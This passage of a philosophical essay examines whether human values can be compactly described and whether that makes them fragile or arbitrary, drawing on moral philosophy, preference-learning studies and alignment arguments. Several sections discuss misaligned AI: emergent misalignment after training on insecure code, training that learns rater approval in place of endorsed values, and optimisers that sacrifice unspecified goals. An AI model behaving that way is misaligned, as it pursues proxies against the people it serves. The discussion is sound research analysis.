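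Michael Gill, in *Humean Moral Pluralism*, also holds that there are several basic moral reasons, but he explains their origin differently. Following David Hume and Adam Smith, he grounds them in human sentiments, and he argues that recent work in moral psychology supports this. He considers his account truer to moral experience than Ross's or any theory with a single principle. Greene's main objection doesn't apply to this view, because if moral reasons come from sentiments, there is no independent truth that the sentiments could fail to match. People who have several basic sentiments should then expect several basic principles.

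A theory like this might be short, since seven principles can be stated briefly and a fixed weight for each would add little. But Ross left the weighing to judgement, and describing what goes into a good judgement might take far longer than stating the principles.

### Patterns a child can learn

Moral particularists think that even a list like Ross's gives principles too large a role. Their main motive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions too. The strongest defensible version of the view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, allows that there may be some moral principles but holds that good moral thinking doesn't depend on them. On this version, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need, and they might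 even lead people into moral error. If particularists are right, a short description of human values seems impossible.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They give an example in which plain facts twice change our verdict on a broken promise. At first we judge that breaking it was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, then return to our first judgement when we learn that many more people died as a result.

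People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the examples would be no guide to new cases, and nobody could learn the words. So right acts must share a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. This is compatible with one feature sometimes counting in favour of an act and sometimes against it, because a pattern can include such reversals. For example, enjoyment can count in favour of an act, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse.

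Particularists answer that the learner acquires a skill. After enough examples, a child sees what cruel acts have in common, much as people learn to recognise a face or a style of painting. But only someone who already has the moral concept can see the resemblance. Particularists call the class of right acts "shapeless", meaning that right acts have no common pattern that can be described in non-moral terms.

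Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that some pattern exists. A child's brain is finite, so as long as a computer could in principle simulate it, some finite program reproduces its verdicts. But that program could be short or long. Suppose verdicts depend on 30 yes-or-no facts about an act. The facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and if the verdicts followed no pattern, a child would have to learn a separate answer for each combination. At the other extreme, a rule that gives each fact a fixed eight-bit weight takes only 240 bits. A child could not learn the billion separate answers, but could learn many patterns that take far more than 240 bits to describe.

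A standard result in learning theory gives a rough idea of how long they could be. Suppose a learner chooses among $N$ possible rules and settles on one that fits every example so far. If the examples are a random sample of the cases the learner will meet later, then

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough for the chosen rule to be wrong in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of later cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting both to 5% and allowing every rule that fits in Arbital's 8,000 bits, $m$ is about 111,000. A child who heard 20 moral verdicts a day would reach that number in about 15 years. Ordinary moral education could therefore, in principle, teach a pattern as long as Arbital's imaginary specification.

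Real children probably need fewer examples, because they are born inclined to notice faces, pain and intentions. But that makes the pattern short to describe only for a learner who already has a child's brain. In the notation of conditional complexity, $K(\text{pattern} \mid \text{brain})$ can be small while $K(\text{pattern})$ is very large. So particularists can be right that nobody could write the pattern down, even if their opponents are right that it exists.

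### What would have to be true of reflection

Moral education also gives people their values as they stand before reflection. If $S$ is what a person values at the start, $F$ is the way they reflect and $R$ is what they end up endorsing, then

$$K(R) \le K(S) + K(F) + c.$$

This is only an upper limit. Someone who reflected by discarding every value except pleasure would finish with the same short list whatever they started with. The messy origin of the starting values $S$ makes the final values $R$ complex only if differences in $S$ lead to detailed differences in $R$. Defenders of complex values therefore need evidence that reflection preserves the accidents of evolution.

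Values could stay complex even if reflection preserved little of their accidental detail. If they started with a million bits of independent detail of this kind and reflection removed 99% of it, the remaining 10,000 bits would still be more than in Arbital's example. To conclude that reflective values are simple, critics have to show that reflection removes nearly everything, and that the reasons for removing it don't apply equally to whatever is left. They also have to explain why people should trust their liking for simple principles, which may be as accidental as a liking for fat. Dai has much less to prove, because he claimed only that the godshatter argument doesn't settle the matter, and he seems to be right.

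Reflection could also shorten the description of a person's values without her giving up anything she cares about. A woman who loves Bach and her two sons might decide that what matters is for people to have music that moves them and family they can protect. She would still play Bach and look after her sons, but these would now be facts about her life, and a description of what she endorses would no longer need to mention them. That description would still contain words such as "moves" and "protect", which would have to be defined.

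## How far can human values be compressed when measured?

Nobody has finished reflecting on their values, so researchers can't measure the values people would hold at the end of reflection. They can record what people say matters to them, which acts people praise and which of two answers people prefer, and many have tried to summarise such records briefly. A strict test of a summary is to hide part of the record and see how much of the hidden part someone can reconstruct from the summary. Psychologists mostly use summaries for other purposes, but machine learning researchers now run this test regularly.

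### Ten values and seven norms

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identifies ten basic values that people in all cultures recognise: achievement, power, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation, benevolence, universalism, conformity, security and tradition. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values go well together and opposite ones conflict. Someone who cares a lot about power, for example, tends to care less about universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of everyone. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) pooled 318 studies to test this arrangement. They sorted countries into eight clusters, and two of the clusters clearly did not fit the circle.

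There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten values, so a complete ranking takes 22 bits, about as much as three typed characters. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the circle into 19 values and tests them on 6,059 people from ten countries. Ranking 19 values still takes only 57 bits.

Schwartz (2012) writes that most of the hundreds of studies using the theory relate people's values to their attitudes, behaviour and background. A ranking of values may help predict such things, but it contains far too little information to reconstruct a person's choices. Two people who both put benevolence first may disagree about whether to lend money to a brother who gambles. Rankings also record only how people differ. Researchers have no reason to ask whether the people in a happy future should be conscious, because nearly everyone would want them to be.

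In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used game theory's distinctions between problems of cooperation to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they expected every culture to approve of: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They then checked anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, more than 600 sources in all according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Wherever these accounts recorded a moral judgement of one of the seven, it was favourable. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in every region of the world.

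This is good evidence that human societies share a short list of norms, but the list leaves out details on which societies differ. In one of the earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues cite as support for reciprocity, 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate. Someone who knew only that a society approves of reciprocating would still need almost a full bit of information to learn whether it accepts blood feuds.

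The theory also resolves conflicts between the norms with one question, "Does this behavior promote cooperation?" By this test, loyalty among bank robbers is bad because it damages a larger form of cooperation, and an employee is right to disobey her boss to report a crime because doing so supports one. But someone has to judge which form of cooperation is larger, and the seven norms don't settle that. The theory covers only morality, while Frankena's list includes beauty and adventure, which we wouldn't expect to be solutions to problems of cooperation.

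### Turning choices into principles

Companies train language models partly on preference data, where each item consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response somebody preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses such data into a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language. A language model proposes rules that would explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges near-duplicates, checks how often each rule predicts the recorded choices and keeps the best ones. A language model then uses the list to judge comparisons, and the list succeeds to the extent that the model's choices match the people's.

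Findeis and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. A model without any list already agreed with most of the human choices, and adding the list made little difference. They then reversed every choice, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. They used half the data to write the list and half to test it. The model agreed with 61% of the reversed choices when it had the list and with 34% when it didn't.

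The list of principles contained information about the choices, but given the model, the single word "reverse" would have summarized them better. A model that agrees with 34% of the reversed choices would agree with 66% of them if it always picked the response it would otherwise reject.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the method with six language models on three datasets. With lists of up to 30 principles, the models reconstructed about 65% of the choices not used to write the list, compared with 50% for guessing. If a judge is right 65% of the time and doesn't indicate which verdicts are doubtful, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.93 bits per comparison, while recording the choice directly takes one bit. The list therefore saves about 0.066 bits per comparison. If each of 30 principles took 100 bits to write down,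 the list would save more bits than it takes to write only after about 45,000 comparisons.

Some of the remaining 0.93 bits must be noise, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, and no principle could predict that. So the 65% figure doesn't show that the principles miss a third of what people care about.

A choice can also have several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asked the user to rephrase this in English. A longer one repeated the two nonsense words and asked what they meant. The person judging them preferred the longer response and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that people like detailed answers.

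Bell and colleagues also point out that preference data will rarely contain principles that the models already follow. If neither response ever leaks private information, people's choices can't show that they care about privacy. When people instead described in general terms how AI should behave, they mentioned safety and fairness much more often. Bell and colleagues wrote a constitution from these descriptions and from people's reasons for their choices, and participants preferred it to one written from choices alone. So a summary of choices, like a survey of differences, tends to leave out whatever all the cases share.

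### Profiles of individual people

If people have different values, a single list of values will fit none of them well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models human answers to Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, as a mixture of rankings that each give every kind of person a score. The most common ranking protects vulnerable people and accounts for 59% of the comparisons, while another protects people of high status and accounts for 26%. A single average ranking would hide this disagreement.

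Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried to describe people one at a time, using six datasets that included political opinions, moral judgements and ratings of how offensive a text is. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict that person's remaining ratings.

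They measured how much each profile helped by comparing the second model's predictions with and without it. If $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average cost of recording a rating for someone who knows only the question, and $H(Y \mid X, V)$ is the cost for someone who also has the profile, the profile's information is

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, V).$$

On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the information that the original ratings supplied when given directly to the second model. This is impressive compression, but the 70% is a share of the improvement in prediction that the ratings provided. Suppose a rating takes 1 bit to record if we know only the question, and 0.8 bits if we also have the person's other ratings. With a profile that kept 70% of that improvement, it would take 0.86 bits, so most of the rating would still be unpredictable.

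Sorensen and colleagues then replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones. Two shared profiles kept 51% of the information for political opinions and 60% for the toxicity of chatbot conversations. In the political data, one of the two groups consisted mostly of self-described liberals and the other almost entirely of conservatives. Eight shared profiles did about as well as giving everyone their own, and once those eight exist, it takes only three bits to specify which one fits a person.

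The method did much worse on hate speech and moral judgements, where shared profiles kept as little as 20% of the information. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether their method missed the right groups or whether no small set of groups exists. The moral dataset's "raters" are values, rights and duties rather than people. There are about 4,500 of them, each with its own verdicts on a range of actions. If these values could be reduced to a handful, a few shared profiles should have predicted the verdicts well. The profiles' failure to do so is modest evidence for the pluralists, who think there are many basic values.

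### What the reader supplies

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes people's preferences in moral dilemmas with ten dimensions that a language model proposed. If a person's position on each dimension took eight bits, their position on all ten would take 80. The high end of one dimension, moral integrity, consists of "actions that align closely with personal ethics, honesty, and moral consistency". A reader who didn't already know what honesty is would need a definition, and according to Arbital, nobody knows how to write a short one.

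The same is true of every short description in these studies. Let $C$ be a set of choices, $L$ the list or profile that summarises them, $M$ the model that reads it, and $F$ the corrections for the cases where the model gets the choice wrong. Then

$$K(C) \le K(L) + K(M) + K(F) + c.$$

The studies report a short $L$, and their accuracy figures measure $F$. But the studies don't count the length of $M$, so they estimate something closer to the conditional complexity $K(C \mid M)$. The model that read Sorensen and colleagues' profiles contains about nine billion numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 18 gigabytes, or 18 million times Arbital's 1,000 bytes. Most of the numbers presumably encode grammar, geography and other things besides values, so this figure is only a very loose upper limit on the model's information about values.

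How well a written principle works depends on which model reads it. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles for the reversed choices. GPT-4o could then follow them, but the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. Clifford and colleagues found that two models can also apply the same principle differently. When both models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73% of the time, while one model agreed with itself on a repeated run about 81% of the time.

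A list also has to say how its principles combine. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles either to a model that read the whole list or to a simple majority vote, in which each principle counted once. The two methods gave the same verdict 73% of the time, which rose to 78% after they refined the principles. They also tried decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of questions about individual principles, and proved that any tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, needs at least

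$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

end points. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. A programmer could write the same rule in one line, as "count the votes".

The compression can still be useful. If the machine using the description can already interpret it well, the conditional complexity may be the only quantity that matters in practice. But a one-page constitution that works for a language model doesn't show that one page can fully describe human values, because the model supplies information that the page leaves out.

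### Knowing and caring

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argued that language models had made some older worries about specifying values out of date. He claimed that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as ordinary people could. If so, he suggested, a programmer could specify human values about that well by using the model's judgments, without having to define friendship or happiness.

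Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a very capable AI would understand what people want. His argument was about getting those values into the AI's preferences, not just into its picture of the world. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes perfectly well without caring about them. Another defender of the older arguments said that the problem had always been to specify values in a way that holds up when something optimises hard for them. Answering ethical questions in ways that please people was much easier, and being able to give a dilemma a thumbs up or thumbs down is not enough to specify human values.

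If Barnett is right, $K(\text{values} \mid \text{model})$ is small, at least for the values behind ordinary judgments, while $K(\text{values})$ may still be large. Yudkowsky's argument holds even if a short description can pick out human values within the model, because training still has to find the right description. "What people would endorse" and "what the people rating the answers will approve of" are both short, and they agree on nearly every ordinary example. Choosing between them takes only one bit of information, but training can't get that bit from examples on which they agree, even a million of them.

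*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns largely from language and which then become attached to simpler reward signals. If so, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has learned from roughly the right material, which would help Barnett's case. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. Even if it is right about the concepts, Yudkowsky's objection is about how they connect to behaviour, which the essay treats as a separate step.

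### A single direction for evil

Language models have also provided a more surprising argument that values are simple. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other researchers later tried other kinds of bad training data, such as false medical advice.

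A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the 2026 post arguing that evolution squeezed human motives through a few narrow channels, cited this research as evidence that values have few dimensions. According to the commenter, models have a concept of general evil that covers bad code, false medical advice and support for Hitler, and it is often controlled by a single direction or a few. A model represents each word it processes as a long series of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in them. The commenter reasoned that if one direction is enough to make a model evil, the model's understanding of morality must occupy a very small part of it.

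Another commenter objected that the model probably has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant". This doesn't mean anyone could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number measures how much of the concept is present, so the alien would have to know the concept already. In a model that uses 4,096 numbers per word, writing down the direction itself would take about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and the direction means nothing without the rest of the model.

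The objection seems right, and the commenter who had raised emergent misalignment largely conceded it. He then suggested that the model's concept of goodness lies in the weights connecting this direction to everything else the model has learned, so the share of weights involved would measure the concept's length. Some models of this kind fit in 8 gigabytes and encode a great deal besides ethics, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit in less than that. This upper limit is eight million times Arbital's 1,000 bytes, so it doesn't undermine the thesis that values are complex.

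Emergent misalignment may show that a wicked model has a short description *given* a good model. The reversed AlpacaEval choices could similarly be described briefly to someone who knew the model's ordinary preferences.

The commenter still expected that fewer than ten factors would explain about 95% of the variation in how people judge actions. The post supports this with *Alignment is Localized*, in which four components covering about 15% of the total variance reproduced nearly all the effect of training a model on preferences. But each factor could need a long description, and how much variation it explains depends on which actions people judge. Hardly any everyday acts would involve a future without conscious beings, so if people judged only such acts, a factor for consciousness would explain almost none of the variation.

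Someone else in the discussion asked whether ethics might be nearly the same as some version of decision theory, the theory of rational choice. Explaining ethics to an alien would then mean explaining that theory and the tastes of the particular community the alien was dealing with. Curry and colleagues give this idea some support by deriving seven norms from game theory. An alien that understood game theory could perhaps work out that humans approve of bravery and fair division. It would still have to learn what frightens humans and what they think is worth dividing, and describing these tastes might take up most of the explanation.

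### Telling values from mistakes

All these methods compress what people choose or say, including their mistakes, which a description of their values should leave out. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the shortest explanation of someone's behaviour is not enough to separate what they want from how they go wrong.

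They describe a person by a policy $\pi$, which states what the person does in every situation. The policy comes from a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An explanation of the person is any pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose a man buys lottery tickets every week and complains about being poor. The natural explanation is that he wants money and misjudges the odds, but the same behaviour could come from other combinations of a reward function (what he wants) and a planner (how he turns wants into actions). He might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does at every moment. He might want nothing and act by reflex. Or he might want to be poor, and be as bad at becoming poor as the natural explanation says he is good at becoming rich. For any reward function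 and any policy, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function.

One would like to dismiss the odd explanations as contrived, but they are short. Anyone who has a pair $(p, R)$ can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

Now take the explanation on which the man wants whatever he does. Its reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and its planner $p_g$ just takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Both are easy to construct from the policy, so

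$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c.$$

Together these give

$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(p, R) + 2c$$

for every pair that explains the behaviour, including the correct one. The same reasoning works for the man who wants nothing. The man who wants to be poor is about as simple as the natural explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a short instruction.

The result depends on a language in which operations such as "apply" and "reverse" are short. Mindermann and Armstrong admit that one could invent a language that made the right answer shortest, but only someone who already knew the right answer could choose a language for that purpose. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A wrong guess about the man's values can also lead to bad results, because whatever policy a machine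 follows on his behalf, there is some reward function for which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible choice of policy and reward.

The theorem also limits what compression can show about the complexity of value. In the explanation where the man wants nothing, his values have almost no content and the planner contains everything. In the explanation where he wants whatever he does, his values are as long as a record of all his behaviour. Both explanations fit equally well and are about as short as an explanation can be, so the length of his values could be anything between these extremes. Measuring how well his choices compress gives the combined length of his planner and values, but not how to divide it between them.

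Mindermann and Armstrong think that separating what people want from the mistakes they make requires normative assumptions about what counts as each, and that observing behaviour cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The assumptions may well be simple, in which case they would add little to a description of human values, but the description would still need them.

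The preference studies already rely on such assumptions. In two of Findeis and colleagues' datasets, a rule in favour of responses that are "overly lengthy" predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to. They call this a bias, and surely few of the people who made those choices would defend a preference for padding. But the rule helps to reconstruct the data, so a method designed only to find the shortest accurate summary would provide no basis for treating it differently from a rule in favour of the truth.

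## Does fragility or arbitrariness follow from complexity?

A long description isn't enough to establish that human values are fragile or arbitrary. The lists of principles in Clifford and colleagues' study failed to reconstruct about a third of people's choices, but errors like these might be harmless or disastrous. Writers who think human values are complex often add that they are fragile. In one short passage, *Value is complex and fragile*, an online introduction to these ideas, goes from evolution's "thousand shards of desire" to philosophers' failure to find simple moral principles, and then to a warning that leaving out something apparently trivial can be disastrous. Other people conclude that values with an accidental evolutionary origin must be arbitrary.

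### A telephone number and a photograph

A ten-digit telephone number, the usual illustration of fragility, takes only about 33 bits to record. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 24 million bits, or perhaps a few million after ordinary compression, yet you would still recognise the people in it if someone replaced one pixel in every hundred with a random colour.

Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the thing described, while fragility also depends on how quickly worth falls as the description goes wrong. Let $U(s)$ measure how good a state of the world $s$ is, and let $s^*$ be the best state possible. An AI that optimises for a slightly different specification $\tilde U$ will choose the state $\tilde s$ that scores highest on $\tilde U$. The share of the possible value that survives is

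$$\frac{U(\tilde s)}{U(s^*)}.$$

Values are fragile if small differences between $U$ and $\tilde U$ bring this share close to zero. $K(U)$ appears nowhere in it.

How fragile a description is also depends on how it is written down. A photograph stored pixel by pixel survives many errors, but a single wrong bit in a compressed file can garble much of it, because compression removes the repetition that made the errors harmless. This complicates Arbital's example of the 1,000-byte definition with 50 bytes missing. If the definition were a program compressed as far as possible, deleting 50 bytes would probably leave a program that didn't run. The example is about losing one idea, that somebody has to be conscious, and a definition with only two requirements would fail just as badly without it.

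### Losing one part

The main source for the fragility thesis is Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might spend the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. A second mind, which valued the feeling of discovery or friendship but not actually discovering anything or having friends, might give itself only those feelings. A third might value everything humans value except subjective experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

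Yudkowsky's claim is more limited than the usual summaries of it. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one would. His three cases support that claim for anyone who shares his reactions, but they can't show how many other parts of human value are equally essential. He says a full defence would draw on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he doesn't try to summarise it.

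Yudkowsky answers the objection that any successful mind would have to get bored. Someone who wants the best meals over a thousand nights of eating out in the same city should try a number of restaurants and then keep going back to the best one. An efficient agent would do this happily, but most people would soon want a change. Yudkowsky concludes that the human wish for steady novelty is one particular product of evolution, and that most possible minds would explore only as much as it served their goals.

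A commenter on the essay *What is human morals and metamorals?* compared human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a formula of 8,000 parts. The commenter regarded the parts as implementation details, because anyone who knew that the aim was to win could throw the formula away and build another player that won as often. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had feelings attached to the 8,000 parts, losing the formula would mean losing everything it cared about. The reply seems right, because details are replaceable only if they are a means to something else that people want, and evolution's details were a means to leaving more descendants, which hardly anyone wants.

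Complexity does make it more likely that a specification will leave something out. Suppose that someone writing a specification has a 1% chance of overlooking each part of a value. They will include all ten parts of a simple value about 90% of the time, but all 1,000 parts of a complex one only about once in 23,000 attempts. Whether this matters depends on how many parts are essential. If only ten of the 1,000 are, the writer will include all the essential ones about 90% of the time.

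### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, leaving something a person cares about out of an AI's goal is certain to harm that person. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

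If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal left out ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to increase something the goal includes. The result needn't be terrible. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a website's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality will raise them to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designer may end up worse off than at the start, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find, but still has 71% of the best possible total.

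Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility $u$, the set of possible states at least as good as $u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. When this holds, a robot with any incomplete goal will eventually push utility below any level you choose, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for some incomplete goal.

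For example, suppose there are two attributes, $a$ and $b$, whose sum can't exceed 10, and

$$U = -2^{-a} - 2^{-b}.$$

Each extra unit of an attribute then helps half as much as the one before, and each unit lost hurts twice as much. In the best state, both attributes are 5 and $U$ is about −0.06. A robot that cares only about $a$ will push $b$ as low as possible. If $b$ can't fall below 0, $U$ ends at about −1. If it can fall to −10, $U$ ends at about −1,024. But if the person's utility were $a+b$, the same robot would do no harm, because every unit it took from $b$ would add a unit to $a$.

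This is good support for fragility, but it has little to do with complexity. My example has only two attributes and a one-line formula, yet the theorem fully applies to it. The theorem also covers only goals that omit an attribute entirely, not goals that include every attribute but give some slightly wrong weights.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss. If the robot can hold constant every attribute its goal leaves out, and the goal matches the person's utility in the attributes it includes, any gain on the goal also raises the person's utility. If the person can also revise the goal repeatedly, it never needs to include more than two attributes at a time, the ones that currently matter most and least for the resources they use. They prove that, under some further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint, this process converges to the best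 possible state, even if there are a thousand attributes and no complete list of them. However, they acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

### Slightly wrong values

Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, such as boredom, which shows little about smaller errors. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look right. Programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. In her view, a person might forget boredom when writing down human values from memory, an approach that seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She thinks a system that learns from a lot of data would make different mistakes.

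A simple calculation supports her distinction. Suppose a person has 100 units of resources to divide between knowledge and friendship, and the value of the result is the product of the two amounts. The best division is 50 each, which gives 2,500. An AI that gives friendship slightly too little weight, and maximises $a\,b^{0.9}$ instead of $ab$, will put about 52.6 units into knowledge and 47.4 into friendship, which gives 2,493, or 99.7% of the best result. An AI that leaves friendship out will put all 100 units into knowledge, which gives zero.

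Grace also argues that "human values" covers a range of values rather than a single set. People probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI with values in this range would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge. She says she can't describe a utility function that is very close to a human one and yet catastrophic, and wonders whether it would have a slightly different concept of justice or give slightly more weight to satisfaction relative to joy.

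Critics replied that her face-generating programs produce typical faces, whereas a powerful AI with a goal would look for the *best* state of the world according to that goal. Suppose a program that scores how face-like images are mistakenly gives one image in a million a higher score than any real face. Someone who picks images at random will hardly ever see the mistake, but someone who searches for the highest-scoring image will find it every time. Critics also pointed out that people are much better at judging faces than possible futures, so the data for training a machine on values could contain errors that nobody notices. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) similarly argues that AI systems' values could differ from ours by more than people usually acknowledge.

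How much this reply matters depends on whether an AI would search so hard. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that systems which arise by rapidly modifying themselves are likely to be utility maximisers, while an economy of less single-minded systems might favour trust and reliability. The calculation above also limits the reply, because an AI that slightly undervalues friendship still ends up close to the true best when it searches harder. The danger comes from errors that are small in ordinary cases and large in unfamiliar ones.

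### When the correlation breaks down

This danger is the subject of the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found, called extremal Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.) Two utility functions may agree closely over the familiar range of possibilities but diverge over the far larger range that extreme optimisation searches. If they diverge, learning that a state scores highest on the wrong function gives no information about its score on the right one. We should then expect the state to be about as good as one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter have no value to anyone.

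Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He uses a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander to illustrate how this could happen. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who believe in strict rules all agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But taken to extremes, their systems might recommend filling the universe with drugged rats, singing hymns forever inside giant gemstones, or strict libertarianism.

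Carlsmith is more troubled by how much the argument would prove. Some of his friends would be happy for people to have wonderful experiences in a simulation, or to repeat the best one forever. If any small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, the futures these friends would choose are worthless to Yudkowsky, and so perhaps are most other people's. The argument might even apply to one person's values before and after reading a book. One could answer that humans would converge on reflection, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has defended this empirical claim. He doubts that other people's best worlds would really be so bad, and suggests that disagreements between people could help show how far extremal Goodhart applies to AI systems.

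Fragility also depends on what kind of value someone has. A person who wants only that nobody should suffer would lose nothing if a machine filled the universe with paperclips. A collector who wants one copy of every book would be satisfied by any future that includes those books. A person who wants as much as possible of one exact kind of happiness has more to lose from a small error, even if the definition of that happiness is short.

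Errors would be less serious if minds tended to recover lost values, much as many lineages evolved eyes independently. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that they would not, because values such as boredom come from one particular history, and once nothing embodies them, nothing will want to bring them back. This part of the argument depends on which values other minds would develop. A value with a short description could be lost for good if no other kind of mind would develop it, while one with a long description might come back if the environment that taught it still existed.

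### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call evolved values arbitrary may mean that the values follow no pattern, that they could have been different, or that nothing justifies them.

In the strictest sense, a list has no pattern if it is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the list itself. The inborn tastes of the animals on the imaginary island of poisonous plants have no pattern in this sense. But each taste is well justified, because the plants it rules out are deadly, and the same tastes would evolve every time evolution was replayed.

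The island could have had different plants, but mathematics offers an example of complexity that isn't arbitrary in this way. Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, as the probability that a program chosen at random will eventually stop. Once the programming language is fixed, no digit of Ω could have been different. Yet no program can print a long run of its digits from the beginning unless it is nearly as long as the run itself.

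The rule for which side of the road to drive on is contingent, meaning it could have been different. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, and recording a country's rule takes one bit. The rule is not patternless, nor is it unjustified, because anyone who drives in Britain has an excellent reason to keep left as long as other drivers do too.

A tendency can also be simple and inevitable without being justified. Hostility towards strangers, like a dislike of cheats, might evolve in every social species, and people who thought about the hostility could still find no reason to endorse it. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay cited the fear and hatred of outsiders as an evolved value that most readers would prefer to be rid of.

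Only patternlessness is directly connected to description length. A contingent value adds the bits needed to specify which alternative occurred, and these may be few. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter, probably Yudkowsky, gave an evolved alien species a high probability of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium probability of human-style boredom and a low probability of a sense of humour. If we read these as 90%, 50% and 5% and treat them as independent, recording that humans ended up with all three takes about 5.5 bits. Describing what people find funny might take far more, but much of that length could come from the things they laugh at.

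### Street's dilemma

The best-known argument about what the evolution of values implies for their justification comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues against realism, the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, even the ones we would have after reflection.

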